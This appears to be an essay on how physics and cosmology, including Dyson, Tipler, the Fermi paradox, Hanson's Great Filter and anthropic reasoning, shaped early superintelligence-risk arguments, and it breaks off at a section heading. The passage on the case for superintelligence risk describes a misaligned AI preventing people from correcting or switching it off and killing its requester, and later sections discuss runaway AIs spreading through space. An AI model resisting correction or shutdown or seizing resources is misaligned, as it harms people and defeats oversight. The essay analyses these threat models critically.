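# How cosmology and physics shaped early arguments about superintelligence risk

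## What early writers on AI risk took from physics

Between about 2000 and 2017, a small group of philosophers, economists, physicists and programmers developed the modern form of the idea that artificial intelligence could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Their main worry was superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every cognitive task. They treated it as an existential risk, meaning one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that definition in a 2002 paper. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates existential risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's paper.

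Much of the early writing on AI risk borrows from cosmology and physics. Bostrom used the number of stars to estimate what humanity could lose. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the absence of aliens was a warning. Other authors compared AI research with the first nuclear chain reactions, or asked how much computation the universe could support before it ran down. The borrowing seems odd at first, because people would build these machines on Earth, and any danger from them would appear here long before it reached another star.

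### The physics

Nothing travels faster than light, which limits what anyone can affect. The future light cone of an event contains all the places and times that a signal from it could reach. The Virgo cluster of galaxies is about 60 million light years away, so nothing people do today can affect it for at least that many years.

Until 1998 most cosmologists expected gravity to be slowing the expansion of the universe, in which case travellers with enough time could reach galaxies at any distance. Then two teams measuring exploding stars in distant galaxies found that the expansion is speeding up. The usual explanation is an energy of empty space. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, puts this at about 70% of the universe's total energy density. A universe like this has an event horizon, a distance beyond which a signal sent now will never arrive. The physicist Frank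 Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, put the region our descendants could reach at 10 billion light years at most; the usual figure for the horizon is now about 16 billion. By either figure the region is finite, and galaxies are continually leaving it.

Entropy measures disorder, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Negentropy is how far a system is from maximum disorder, and so how much useful work or computation it can do. A hot star in a cold sky has plenty of it, while a gas at a uniform temperature has none. Heat death, the state in which no usable energy differences remain, is a long way off. Dyson (1979) estimates in *Time Without End* that the longest-lived stars will run out of fuel after about 10¹⁴ years, about 7,000 times the present age of the universe. People worried about heat death well before they worried about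 computers. Beard and Torres quote the American geologist Alexander Winchell, who in 1870 pictured the last man on a frozen Earth.

Computers also need negentropy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The coldest natural surroundings widely available today are the radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 2.73 kelvin, where the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 2.73 × 0.693, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. The minimum is about 110 times higher at room temperature, so anyone who wanted the most computation from a fixed store of energy would do it in the cold.

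For energy, writers on the far future usually turn to the Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star that would catch most of its light. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers might look for such swarms. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion. For travel to other stars, these writers turn to the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a self-copying machine is possible in theory. If each probe builds two copies, the fortieth generation has about a trillion probes, more than the number of stars in the Milky Way.

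The Fermi paradox is the tension between expecting many alien civilisations and seeing none, and its name is misleading. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) draws on letters from three physicists who were at lunch with Enrico Fermi at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked "where is everybody?" None of them recalled Fermi doubting that aliens exist. One remembered him wondering whether interstellar flight was impossible, or not worth the effort. Michael Hart made the stronger argument, that aliens do not exist because they are not here, in 1975, and the phrase "Fermi's paradox" appeared in print only in 1977. Gray points out that Hart's argument assumes that star travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that the Earth would be among their colonies, and that the colonies would last for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions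 could be false.

The last borrowed idea is the observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can observe only conditions that allow us to exist. For instance, every observer will find that life began on its home planet, however rare life is, so the fact that life began on Earth is very weak evidence of how often life begins. Some authors draw bolder conclusions from related reasoning. Ćirković repeats a standard illustration with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. A ball drawn at random from one of them is number 7. If both urns were equally likely at first, the probability that the ball came from the small urn is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.000001), or about 0.99999. The "doomsday argument" applies this reasoning to people. It holds that someone who is roughly the sixty-billionth human should favour a final total of 100 billion humans over a total of 10¹⁸,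 and so expect the species to end fairly soon. The step from balls to people is contentious because, unlike the ball, we were not drawn at random.

### Dyson, Tipler and Barrow

When Dyson, who worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wrote about the far future in 1979, he found only a handful of earlier papers by physicists on the end of the universe, and complained of their "apologetic or jocular style". His own paper, published in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, had more than a hundred numbered equations. In it he insisted that nobody could calculate the long-range future in detail without including the effects of life and intelligence.

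Dyson asked whether life could go on for ever in a universe that expands and cools for ever, with only a finite store of energy. He assumed that a mind's experiences depend on its structure, not its material, so a copy adapted to a lower temperature would have the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature, it would live at half the speed and use a quarter of the power. Slowing down is not enough, because a very cold body radiates its waste heat poorly. Dyson therefore added hibernation, in which a society sleeps for a growing share of the time while its radiators keep working. If both the temperature and the waking share fall as t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe, total experienced time grows as t^(1−2α) and power consumption falls as t^(−3α). For any α between 1/3 and 1/2, experienced time has no upper limit, but total energy use is finite. A society as complex as present-day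 humanity would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules in total. Dyson equated this to about eight hours of the Sun's output, though it is actually a little over four.

Dyson's analysis assumes that the expansion of the universe does not accelerate. He expected new galaxies to keep coming into view, so that the sky would never go dark. The 1998 discovery that the expansion is accelerating reversed that picture, and the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman soon contested his result on immortality. The paper's influence did not depend on whether he was right. Prospect's *The science of eternity* credits Dyson with making this kind of study more respectable, and later writers kept his way of treating a civilisation as a physical process with an energy budget and a temperature.

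A year later, Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level" (quoted in Gray). In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper, Tipler assumes that stars lie five light years apart and that a probe travels at a twentieth of the speed of light, then needs a century to copy itself and its rocket. Each hop takes 200 years, so the frontier advances by 2.5 light years a century and the probes cover the galaxy in about 4 million years. With the rockets of the 1970s it would take 300 million years, which is still short compared with the age of the galaxy. Tipler estimated that starting would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme, because the sender pays for only the first few probes. He thought humanity already had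 the rockets to start, but not the computers.

So this argument about aliens included human-level AI from the beginning, along with the problem of control, which Tipler did not take very seriously. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's reply to him that any species clever enough to build such probes would realise how dangerous they were. When Tipler restated his case in 2007, he granted that people might worry about the machines escaping control. But he wrote that the machines would be "our mind children", and that the same fear applies to our biological descendants, who will not be *Homo sapiens* in the far future either. Writers on AI risk kept the idea of the probes but could not dismiss the worry as Tipler did, because their concern was what such descendants would want.

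Tipler then wrote a long book with the cosmologist John Barrow, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). They argued that once space travel begins, no further physical barrier stops our descendants from colonising much of the visible cosmos, and that life today has cosmic significance because of what later life may do. They also set out four versions of anthropic reasoning. The weak version holds that the physical quantities we observe must have values that allow carbon-based life to evolve somewhere. The philosopher John Earman found it hard to see this as more than a tautology. That seems fair, although a tautology can still prevent careless inferences, such as those from the existence of life on Earth. The boldest version holds that information processing must arise and will then never disappear. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books placed that version outside science, among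 "clouds of metaphysics and fantasy".

The boldest version, Tipler's, held that the laws of physics guarantee the survival of intelligence. Nobody worried about existential risk could use it, because it made a catastrophe on Earth at worst a local setback. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, thinkers assumed for most of Western history that value could not be destroyed. Tipler had in effect revived that assumption with equations. His prediction required a universe that eventually collapses, however, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) noted that the evidence for endless expansion had falsified it. Writers on AI risk kept the idea of an enormous future but dropped the guarantee, so the future became something that people could lose.

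### The Extropians list

Many of those writers met on the Extropians' email list. Max More and Tom Morrow had started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Extropians were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and libertarian ideas strongly influenced the early movement.

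Bostrom remembers Hanson and Anders Sandberg, later his colleague at Oxford, as among the more thoughtful regulars on the list in the mid-1990s. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) places Bostrom on the list too, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young autodidact whose excitement about AI later turned to terror. Bostrom had done postgraduate work in astrophysics and general relativity, and Hanson had a master's degree in physics, so they hardly needed the list to learn physics.

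Dyson and Tipler were nevertheless ordinary topics of conversation on the list. In August 1998, list member Bryan Moss (1998) asked in *Life in an Open Universe* whether anything larger than a dust grain could survive into Dyson's remote future, and whether some limit on complexity would stop "Jupiter Brains", computers the size of planets, from working. Moss preferred Dyson's scenario because it has limits, and called Tipler's "omniboring" because it ends in omniscience. This one post shows that people Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued with were discussing these ideas, but not where either of them learned their cosmology. List members had also discussed the puzzle of the silent sky in 1996.

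The following month the list debated superhuman AI, and the posts that Hanson kept from that debate concern computing power and growth rates rather than light cones. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring extremely rapid change. Hanson objected that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the past century without much effect on growth. The programmer Hal Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that there might still be too little computing power in the world to make a difference. He thought it plausible that problem-solving ability would grow in step with total computing power, perhaps to billions of times what humanity had then. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy, output might double every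 two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough to fit Vinge's claim.

### The case for superintelligence risk

The basic case for worry is also earthbound. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves AI design and each improvement speeds the next. A very capable system will pursue the goals it actually has, and a mistake in its design may make these differ from what its makers wanted. With a large enough intellectual advantage, it could prevent people from correcting it or switching it off, and it would have a reason to do so if they stood between it and its goal. In a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper that Beard and Torres quote, someone asks a superintelligence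 to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.

None of these steps involves cosmology. In Bostrom's story the machine uses the matter of the whole solar system, but the person who asked would also die if it used only the matter of one city. Someone who believed that the universe ended at the Moon's orbit could accept the whole argument, or reject it for Hanson's reasons, which concern the speed of growth. Physics can still change how much people think they would lose in a catastrophe, how probable they think one is, or what they expect a machine to do once it is more powerful than humans.

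Whether each borrowing from physics was legitimate has to be judged separately, using the same four questions. What did the author claim, and what calculation supported it? Who used the claim, given that a physicist's estimate can end up in an argument the physicist never made? What priority did the claim change, for example by leading anyone to favour safety over speed, or to put AI ahead of some other danger? Does the inference hold, both as physics and as a reason for the conclusion about AI that people drew from it?

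## The Great Filter: does the silent sky say anything about AI?

Tipler took the empty sky as evidence that there are no aliens, while Hanson used it to ask about humanity's own prospects. In *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), which he was circulating in draft by 1996, he argued that something stops nearly all dead matter from becoming life that spreads across space. He called this obstacle, or series of obstacles, the Great Filter, and asked how much of it humanity had already passed.

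### Nine stages and one observation

Hanson first had to explain why anyone would expand at all. Life on Earth has moved into nearly every niche it could reach, and it takes only a few individuals to start. He expected the same of our descendants. Most might prefer to stay at home, but some would leave unless a strong world government controlled child-bearing, economic growth and even the spread of ideas. He thought humanity had a better than one in a thousand chance of starting a near-light-speed "explosion" of colonisation within a million years. AI was part of the argument from the start as a means of colonising the universe, because he pictured the fast colonists as self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram, either artificial minds or software copies of human ones.

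Colonists on that scale would be hard to miss. They would take asteroids apart for material, surround stars with collectors, and perhaps dismantle the stars. Astronomers see nothing like this, and they can explain the planets, the stars and other galaxies with ordinary physics. Hanson concluded that none of the billion trillion stars in our past light cone had produced such an explosion. He then listed the stages between a dead star system and colonisation:

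1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where humanity is now
9. A colonisation explosion

Biologists have plausible accounts of how each early stage led to the next, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how stage 8 leads to stage 9. These accounts cannot all be right, because if every step were fairly easy, we would see signs of alien engineering in the sky.

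A universe with 10²⁰ stars and no colonisers illustrates the trade-off. If one star in 10¹⁸ produces a civilisation at our stage, there have been about a hundred of them, and it would not be surprising if all had failed to expand even with a one in a hundred chance each. If one star in 10¹² does, there have been a hundred million, and the chance for each is probably not much better than one in a hundred million. Our prospects are therefore worse if our stage was easy to reach. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, used a logarithmic scale to argue that if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonisation. For a filter of twenty powers of ten, a tenth is two powers of ten, or a one in a hundred chance.

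For this reason Hanson thought that evidence of aliens would be bad news. In August 1996 a group of scientists reported possible traces of life in a meteorite from Mars. If Martian life had begun independently, the earliest steps must be easy, and more of the filter would lie elsewhere, possibly ahead of us. But if a rock had carried life from one planet to the other, we would have learned very little.

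Even a filter ahead of us need not mean extinction, because star travel may be much harder than it looks, and humanity could survive for a very long time without getting far. Colonists might also leave stars looking natural, so we would not notice them. Hanson found it less plausible that advanced civilisations lose interest in expanding, because nearly all of them would have to do so. He guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps, which would put it behind us.

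### Five locks in an hour

Hanson, extending earlier work by the physicist Brandon Carter, explained why the first step was not necessarily easy even though life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled.

Suppose that a burglar has one hour to open five locks, in order, by trying combinations at random. The locks have from one to five dials, each with ten digits. The chance of opening all five in time is about one in ten thousand. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in the rare cases where the burglar succeeds:

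| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The last lock is ten times harder than the one before it, yet in the successful attempts both take about a quarter of an hour. To see why, suppose a single lock takes 100 hours to open on average. The chance of opening it during the first hour is tiny and almost the same in every minute. If it does open within that hour, it is about equally likely to open early or late, so the average time is half an hour. A lock that takes 10,000 hours on average is a hundred times less likely to open in the first hour, but when it does, the average time is still half an hour.

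If step *i* has a small chance *fᵢ* of success per unit of time, the joint probability density of the steps' durations is roughly the product *f₁f₂…fₙ*, whatever the durations are. Given that all *n* steps succeed within a window of length *W*, the distribution of their durations therefore doesn't depend on how hard each step is. Each hard step takes about *W*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the same amount of time is left over at the end.

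Like the successful burglar, our ancestors passed every step in time, or we would not be here to ask, so the dates in the fossil record cannot show how hard the hardest steps were. Hanson did find roughly similar gaps between the major changes: about 0.5 billion years from the cooling of the Earth to the first evidence of life, 2.0 billion more to large complex cells, and then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion. The 2.0 billion year gap is much longer than the others, and he discussed several complications, such as the long wait for the oceans' iron to oxidise before oxygen could build up in the air. After adjusting for these, he estimated seven to nine hard steps, with a typical duration of 0.3 billion years.

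Nine hard steps, plus finding the right planet at the start and surviving at the end, make eleven. If each step lets through one candidate in a hundred, one in 10²² passes them all, which is about enough to explain the silence. Humanity would then have a 1% chance of surviving. But the steps need not be equally hard. Biology could account for the whole filter, in which case the silent sky is no reason for alarm.

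### Could anyone outwit the filter?

Hanson's draft suggested that if much of the filter lies ahead, people should take extra care, for instance by protecting ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth. On the Extropians list in August 1996, Bostrom doubted that this would help. Millions of similar civilisations would presumably have thought of any solution that humans could find, so why should we "outwit doom when everybody else failed"? Perhaps, he wrote, humanity should do something so absurd that nobody else would have tried it, like chopping off the right arm of every newborn. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that he would be very hard to persuade of that example. Whether extra care would help, he wrote, depended on how much of the filter remained. There might not be much we could do, but "hard times are no reason to give up".

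A month later another member, Hara Ra, brought AI into the discussion. Ra wrote that the filter might lie ahead, because AIs have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems, or everything collapses. Hanson (1996) replied in a second message to the thread but did not address the point about AI. He wrote that a filter ahead would leave humanity only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonisation, and that people should then become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios". That figure is the worst case, because it assumes that the entire filter is still to come.

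Bostrom's objection is better than his example. Carl Shulman, who also wrote on AI risk, sharpened the objection in *Future Filter Fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) with a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. If nearly all civilisations like ours fail, then nearly all of their plans to avoid failure don't work, and our adopting a plan is evidence that it won't work either. To trust the plan, we would need to think it very good on its merits and also be confident that hardly any other civilisation had one as good. Knowing about the Great Filter would not give us that confidence, since any civilisation with telescopes could work it out. Shulman allowed that a plan might still improve our odds while leaving failure almost certain.

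So the filter is an awkward argument for taking precautions. The more of it lies ahead of us, the more we have to fear, but the less reason we have to expect caution to help. The filter also does not identify the danger. Hanson mentions nuclear war, ecological collapse and physics experiments that might destroy the world, and he suggests precautions including sealed refuges like Biosphere 2. His list of disasters does not include unfriendly AI, this circle's later term for a superintelligence with goals harmful to people.

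### Why a superintelligence makes a poor filter

A filter has to prevent colonisation, as a nuclear war that left no survivors would. A superintelligence that killed its makers and then spread through space to gather more matter would not be a filter, because it would colonise space itself, probably more effectively than the species it replaced. Astronomers on another planet would see the same dismantled stars whether the species or its superintelligence had done the colonising.

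Hanson made the point in a parenthesis on his blog: "And this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". In November 2010, Katja Grace published a post titled *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. She was well placed to raise the issue, since the Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace* lists visiting fellowships at both Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but it had since turned to AI's dangers.

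Gregory Lewis (2012), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, extended Hanson's parenthetical remark. If civilisations like ours are common and AI usually destroys them, we should see their AIs spreading or already be dead. Lewis also made the stronger claim that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should worry about AI, because whatever stops other civilisations does so without producing an expanding machine. Conversely, someone confident that AI is the main existential risk should conclude that few civilisations get as far as ours.

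A small example shows when this holds. Suppose that civilisations at our stage are either rare, with no others in view, or common, with a thousand in view. Suppose also that AI is either dangerous, so that each civilisation has a 10% chance of building one that kills it and spreads visibly, or fairly safe, so that the chance is one in ten thousand. Everyone who escapes this fate stays at home or dies quietly. Give the four combinations equal probability at the start:

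| Civilisations | AI | Probability before looking | Chance of a silent sky | Probability after looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | Dangerous | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| Rare | Fairly safe | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| Common | Dangerous | 25% | 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, practically zero | 0% |
| Common | Fairly safe | 25% | 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 90% | 31% |

Lewis is right about the tension. Someone sure that civilisations are common can now rule out dangerous AI, but someone sure that they are rare still gives it a 50% probability. Overall, the probability of dangerous AI falls from 50% to 34%. The size of this drop depends heavily on the initial probability that civilisations are common. If that was only 5%, the probability of dangerous AI falls only from 50% to 49%.

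The argument also assumes that civilisations without runaway AI keep quiet. If civilisations that build safe AI go on to colonise the galaxy, a thousand of them would be as conspicuous as a thousand runaway machines, so the silence rules out the last row of the table as well. That leaves only the two cases where civilisations are rare, and the probability of dangerous AI returns to 50%. The silent sky is evidence against AI risk only to the extent that something else stops civilisations quietly. In the LessWrong discussion of Lewis's post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one commenter pointed out that anyone who believes in a late filter would then have to believe in some unidentified danger much more likely than an uncontrolled AI.

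Lewis acknowledged that people could have other grounds for worrying about AI. Perhaps a planet has a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving an intelligence explosion. Such a universe would look just like ours, even though AI would be extremely dangerous.

Commenters also discussed whether anyone had used the silent sky as an argument for AI risk. One, writing as an insider at the Singularity Institute, said that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle, and that nobody there had ever thought otherwise. Another knew of no writer who had made the argument, but a third soon pointed to a blog post by the futurist George Dvorsky and an entry in Wikipedia's list of explanations. A more prominent example was Bostrom's 2008 essay on the filter, *Where Are They?*, which included a superintelligence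 with destructive goals in its list of candidates. Still, the main case for worrying about AI never depended on this argument.

A short LessWrong post of August 2014, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, reversed the argument. It argued that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before anyone can build one. If AI is easy, we are already close to building it, so the filter must be behind us. AI has since proved easier than many people expected in 2014. On this reasoning, that is mild evidence that the filter is behind us, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will be safe. Commenters on the post objected that something might reliably destroy civilisations just before they build AI, though it would have to do so regardless of the order in which they invented things.

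### Fast AIs and AIs that stay at home

The argument so far assumes that we would see an expanding AI before it reached us. Several people in the 2012 thread doubted this. A probe crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives only about 100 years after the light from its launch. A young civilisation would see an empty sky until shortly before the probe arrived, and would not survive its arrival. This is an observation selection effect, because anyone who can ask about the silence must be somewhere that no wave of colonisation has reached.

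The reply in the thread was that the effect does not explain enough, because speed can hide any particular wave but cannot easily explain why none has arrived in billions of years. If intelligent life were common and expanded like this, the first civilisations would have taken most of the available planets long ago, and the great majority of observers who ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the history of the universe than we do.

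*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a later paper by Hanson and three co-authors, argues that we may see no aliens because they expand so fast. If life has to pass *n* hard steps, the chance that it has done so by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*, so most advanced life should appear late, around small stars that will last for trillions of years. By that reasoning, humans look surprisingly early. The paper's explanation is that "grabby" aliens, who expand fast and change whatever they occupy, will have filled the universe before most latecomers can evolve. The model estimates that they already occupy 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. In the model, we do not see them because they travel almost as fast as their light, and we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

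In this model the silence is compatible with many colonisers, provided they are rare enough per galaxy and expand fast enough. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* said that "paperclippers", AIs that turn everything into something pointless like paperclips, would probably become grabby too. A universe half full of such machines would look the same from here as one half full of thriving alien societies. But the model depends on humans being early, which in turn depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable.

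AI could also still be the filter if most dangerous AIs never expand. Someone trying to build a safe machine, or a weapon, might give it goals confined to one planet. One commenter in 2012 imagined an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates everyone's pleasure centres, blows up the Sun, and shuts down with its task complete. Another replied that an AI trying to maximise its probability of success would send out probes anyway, in case the job was not quite finished. The same dispute came up in 2014 over energy. Energy is useful for nearly any goal, but a machine whose goals are confined to one planet may have no use for energy that takes a hundred thousand years to fetch.

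AIs with modest goals seem quite possible, but they can explain the silent sky only if almost all dangerous AIs have such goals. If a million civilisations have built dangerous AIs and even one machine in a thousand expands, there should be about a thousand expanding machines. Hanson's objection to wise and peaceful aliens as an explanation applies equally to unambitious machines.

Lewis's 2012 objection applies in full to the best-known recent attempt to make AI the filter, and is its main weakness. In 2024 the radio astronomer Michael Garrett argued in *Acta Astronautica* that superintelligence arrives before a civilisation has settled securely on more than one planet, and that technical civilisations therefore typically last less than 200 years. He called for rapid regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on several planets. His argument explains well enough why radio searches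 have found nothing. If one technical civilisation appears in the galaxy each year and lasts 200 years, only 200 exist at any time, scattered among more than a hundred billion stars. But at that rate, a billion would have appeared in the last billion years. For Garrett's account to hold, the AI in every one of those billion cases must have destroyed itself along with its makers or stayed too close to home for us to notice.

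### Arguing from our own existence

Our existence may help locate the filter even if the silence alone cannot. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more people you might be. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely at first and both have silent skies. In one, a million civilisations reach our stage and almost all of them then fail. In the other, only one reaches it, and its prospects are good. Under SIA, the first is a million times as likely as the second because it contains a million times as many civilisations in our position, so the filter is probably ahead of us.

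Much depends on whether SIA is true. Its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), gives more weight to worlds where the people you might be make up a larger fraction of some chosen reference class. Applying SSA to birth order gives the doomsday argument, the urn argument of Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version that uses time instead of birth order. If we are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that history. Since the species is about 200,000 years old, this implies a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

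SIA removes the original doomsday argument. A world with 10¹⁸ humans in total has ten million times as many people as one with 10¹¹. SSA makes it ten million times less likely that you would be roughly the sixty-billionth human in the larger world, but SIA makes that world ten million times more likely to begin with, so the two factors cancel. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* points out that it is odd for a principle that escapes one doomsday argument to produce another once the Great Filter is involved. This happens because SIA counts people in our position, and there are more of them if reaching our stage was easy, but not if humanity has a long future.

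Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, examined SIA, SSA and a third principle that usually agrees with SIA. She found that SIA and the third principle reliably raise the expected risk of extinction, while the result for SSA depends on the reference class. At most one of the three can be correct, but *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* argues that we need not know which one to worry more, provided something like one of them is correct. Since an expanding AI is not a filter, SIA does not raise its probability, and Grace concluded that AI becomes less of a concern relative to other risks. Acting on this conclusion would have meant moving effort from AI towards risks that could be filters.

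There are good reasons to take this argument less seriously. One early supporter of Grace's model withdrew that support in *SIA won't doom you*, objecting that arguments about the filter depend on time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and an empty sky is much weaker evidence of a filter in a young universe, where nobody has had time to cross it. Another problem is that SIA favors hypotheses on which many people are simulated. A commenter in the 2012 thread supposed a one in a million chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people in our position by billions to one. SIA would then make it likely that we are simulated, and the sky we see might not be evidence about the real one. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* develops this conflict. Anyone who accepts what SIA implies about the filter has to accept what it implies about simulations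 too, and few people who worried about extinction were reasoning on that basis.

The doomsday argument, which Leslie and Gott used to estimate how long humans will last, is hard to apply to AI. If an AI kills everyone and then fills the galaxy with thinking machines, the number of observers has either fallen or risen enormously, depending on whether the machines belong in the reference class. There is no agreed method for choosing a reference class.

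### How surprising is the silence?

Without SIA, the case for a late filter rests on the feeling that an empty universe is surprising. A commenter in the 2012 thread had already questioned this, arguing that it would be much less surprising if fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produced intelligent life than if fewer than one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ avoided destroying itself. Nobody knows how life began, so its probability could be almost any small number. People know far more about wars and disasters, and nothing they know suggests a failure rate that close to 100%.

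Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, all then at the Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the usual way of using the Drake equation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The equation estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets where life begins. Most users put in one best guess for each factor, and the paper shows with a toy example how badly this can mislead. Suppose there are nine factors, and all anyone knows is that each lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of finding it empty would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21% of the time. The average is still 100, because a few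 crowded galaxies pull it up.

The real uncertainties are much wider than in the example, especially for the origin of life, where estimates span hundreds of powers of ten. After allowing for these uncertainties and for the silence, the three put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. The silence mostly lowers the estimate for the origin of life, because that estimate is the most uncertain, and barely changes the expected lifespan of a civilisation.

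The ranges are wide and depend on how the three researchers modelled chemistry that nobody understands, but this is still the best answer available to Hanson's "ominous question" of how far along the filter we are. It puts most of the weight on the rows of the earlier table where civilisations are rare, and in those rows the silent sky doesn't change the probability that AI is dangerous. Finding independent life on Mars or a signal from another star would reopen the question by making the early steps look easier, though quiet disasters would still be the more likely explanation for the silence.

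## Astronomical waste: from an astronomer's call for haste to Bostrom's case for safety

If we see no sign of other civilizations because there are none, the stars are unclaimed and nearly all of their light goes to waste. In the early 2000s, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Bostrom each tried to estimate how many lives that light could support, and both got enormous numbers. Ćirković concluded that humanity should hurry into space, while Bostrom concluded that it should accept a very long delay if this made its survival even slightly more likely. The two had already written together about the accelerating universe, and each thanked the other for help with his paper.

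### The end of leisure

Ćirković made his case with a story about another civilisation. Its astronomers believe that their universe contains only ordinary matter and will expand forever at a slowing rate. It has infinitely many galaxies and no event horizon. Their counterpart of Dyson calculates that life could continue forever, and a few theorists hope to draw energy from slight differences in the expansion rate in different directions. Since there seems to be time for everything, people devote themselves to art and the quality of life and leave space travel for later.

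Then, as on Earth in 1998, two teams find that the expansion is accelerating, which leaves the civilisation with an event horizon and a finite supply of energy. It can no longer hope to draw energy from uneven expansion, because acceleration smooths out the unevenness. Dyson's plan fails too, since it depends on living at ever lower temperatures and an accelerating universe has a minimum temperature. In our universe this is a few times 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and cooling anything below it takes energy. "There could be no more leisurely activities", Ćirković wrote, and he expected heavy spending on interstellar travel. He thought that humanity was going through a milder form of the same revolution, because our astronomers had never agreed on the optimistic picture.

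The story works only if the civilisation wants as much life as possible. Ćirković conjectured that intelligent communities tend, other things being equal, to maximise their total number of "observer-moments", which are short stretches of one observer's experience. If N(t) is the number of observers at time t, and σ(t) is the average rate at which each has observer-moments, the total Θ is the integral of N(t)σ(t) over the civilisation's lifetime.

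Bostrom had used observer-moments to refine the doomsday argument and similar reasoning, where it seems wrong to count someone who lives for a day the same as someone who lives for a million years. Ćirković turned them into a measure of success. The original reasoning doesn't support that step, because even if we should reason as if our present moment were a random draw from all the moments that observers ever have, it doesn't follow that more moments would be better. Ćirković admitted that his conjecture was highly uncertain and offered it as a working hypothesis. He added that maximising observer-moments need only be one of a civilisation's goals.

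The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating also matters less to the argument than it seems to, because it doesn't change how much starlight is wasted each century. That amount depends on how fast stars burn, which is the same with or without acceleration. Acceleration does matter to the total, because it makes the supply of starlight finite, and a century of waste reduces a finite supply but not an infinite one.

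### The price of a century

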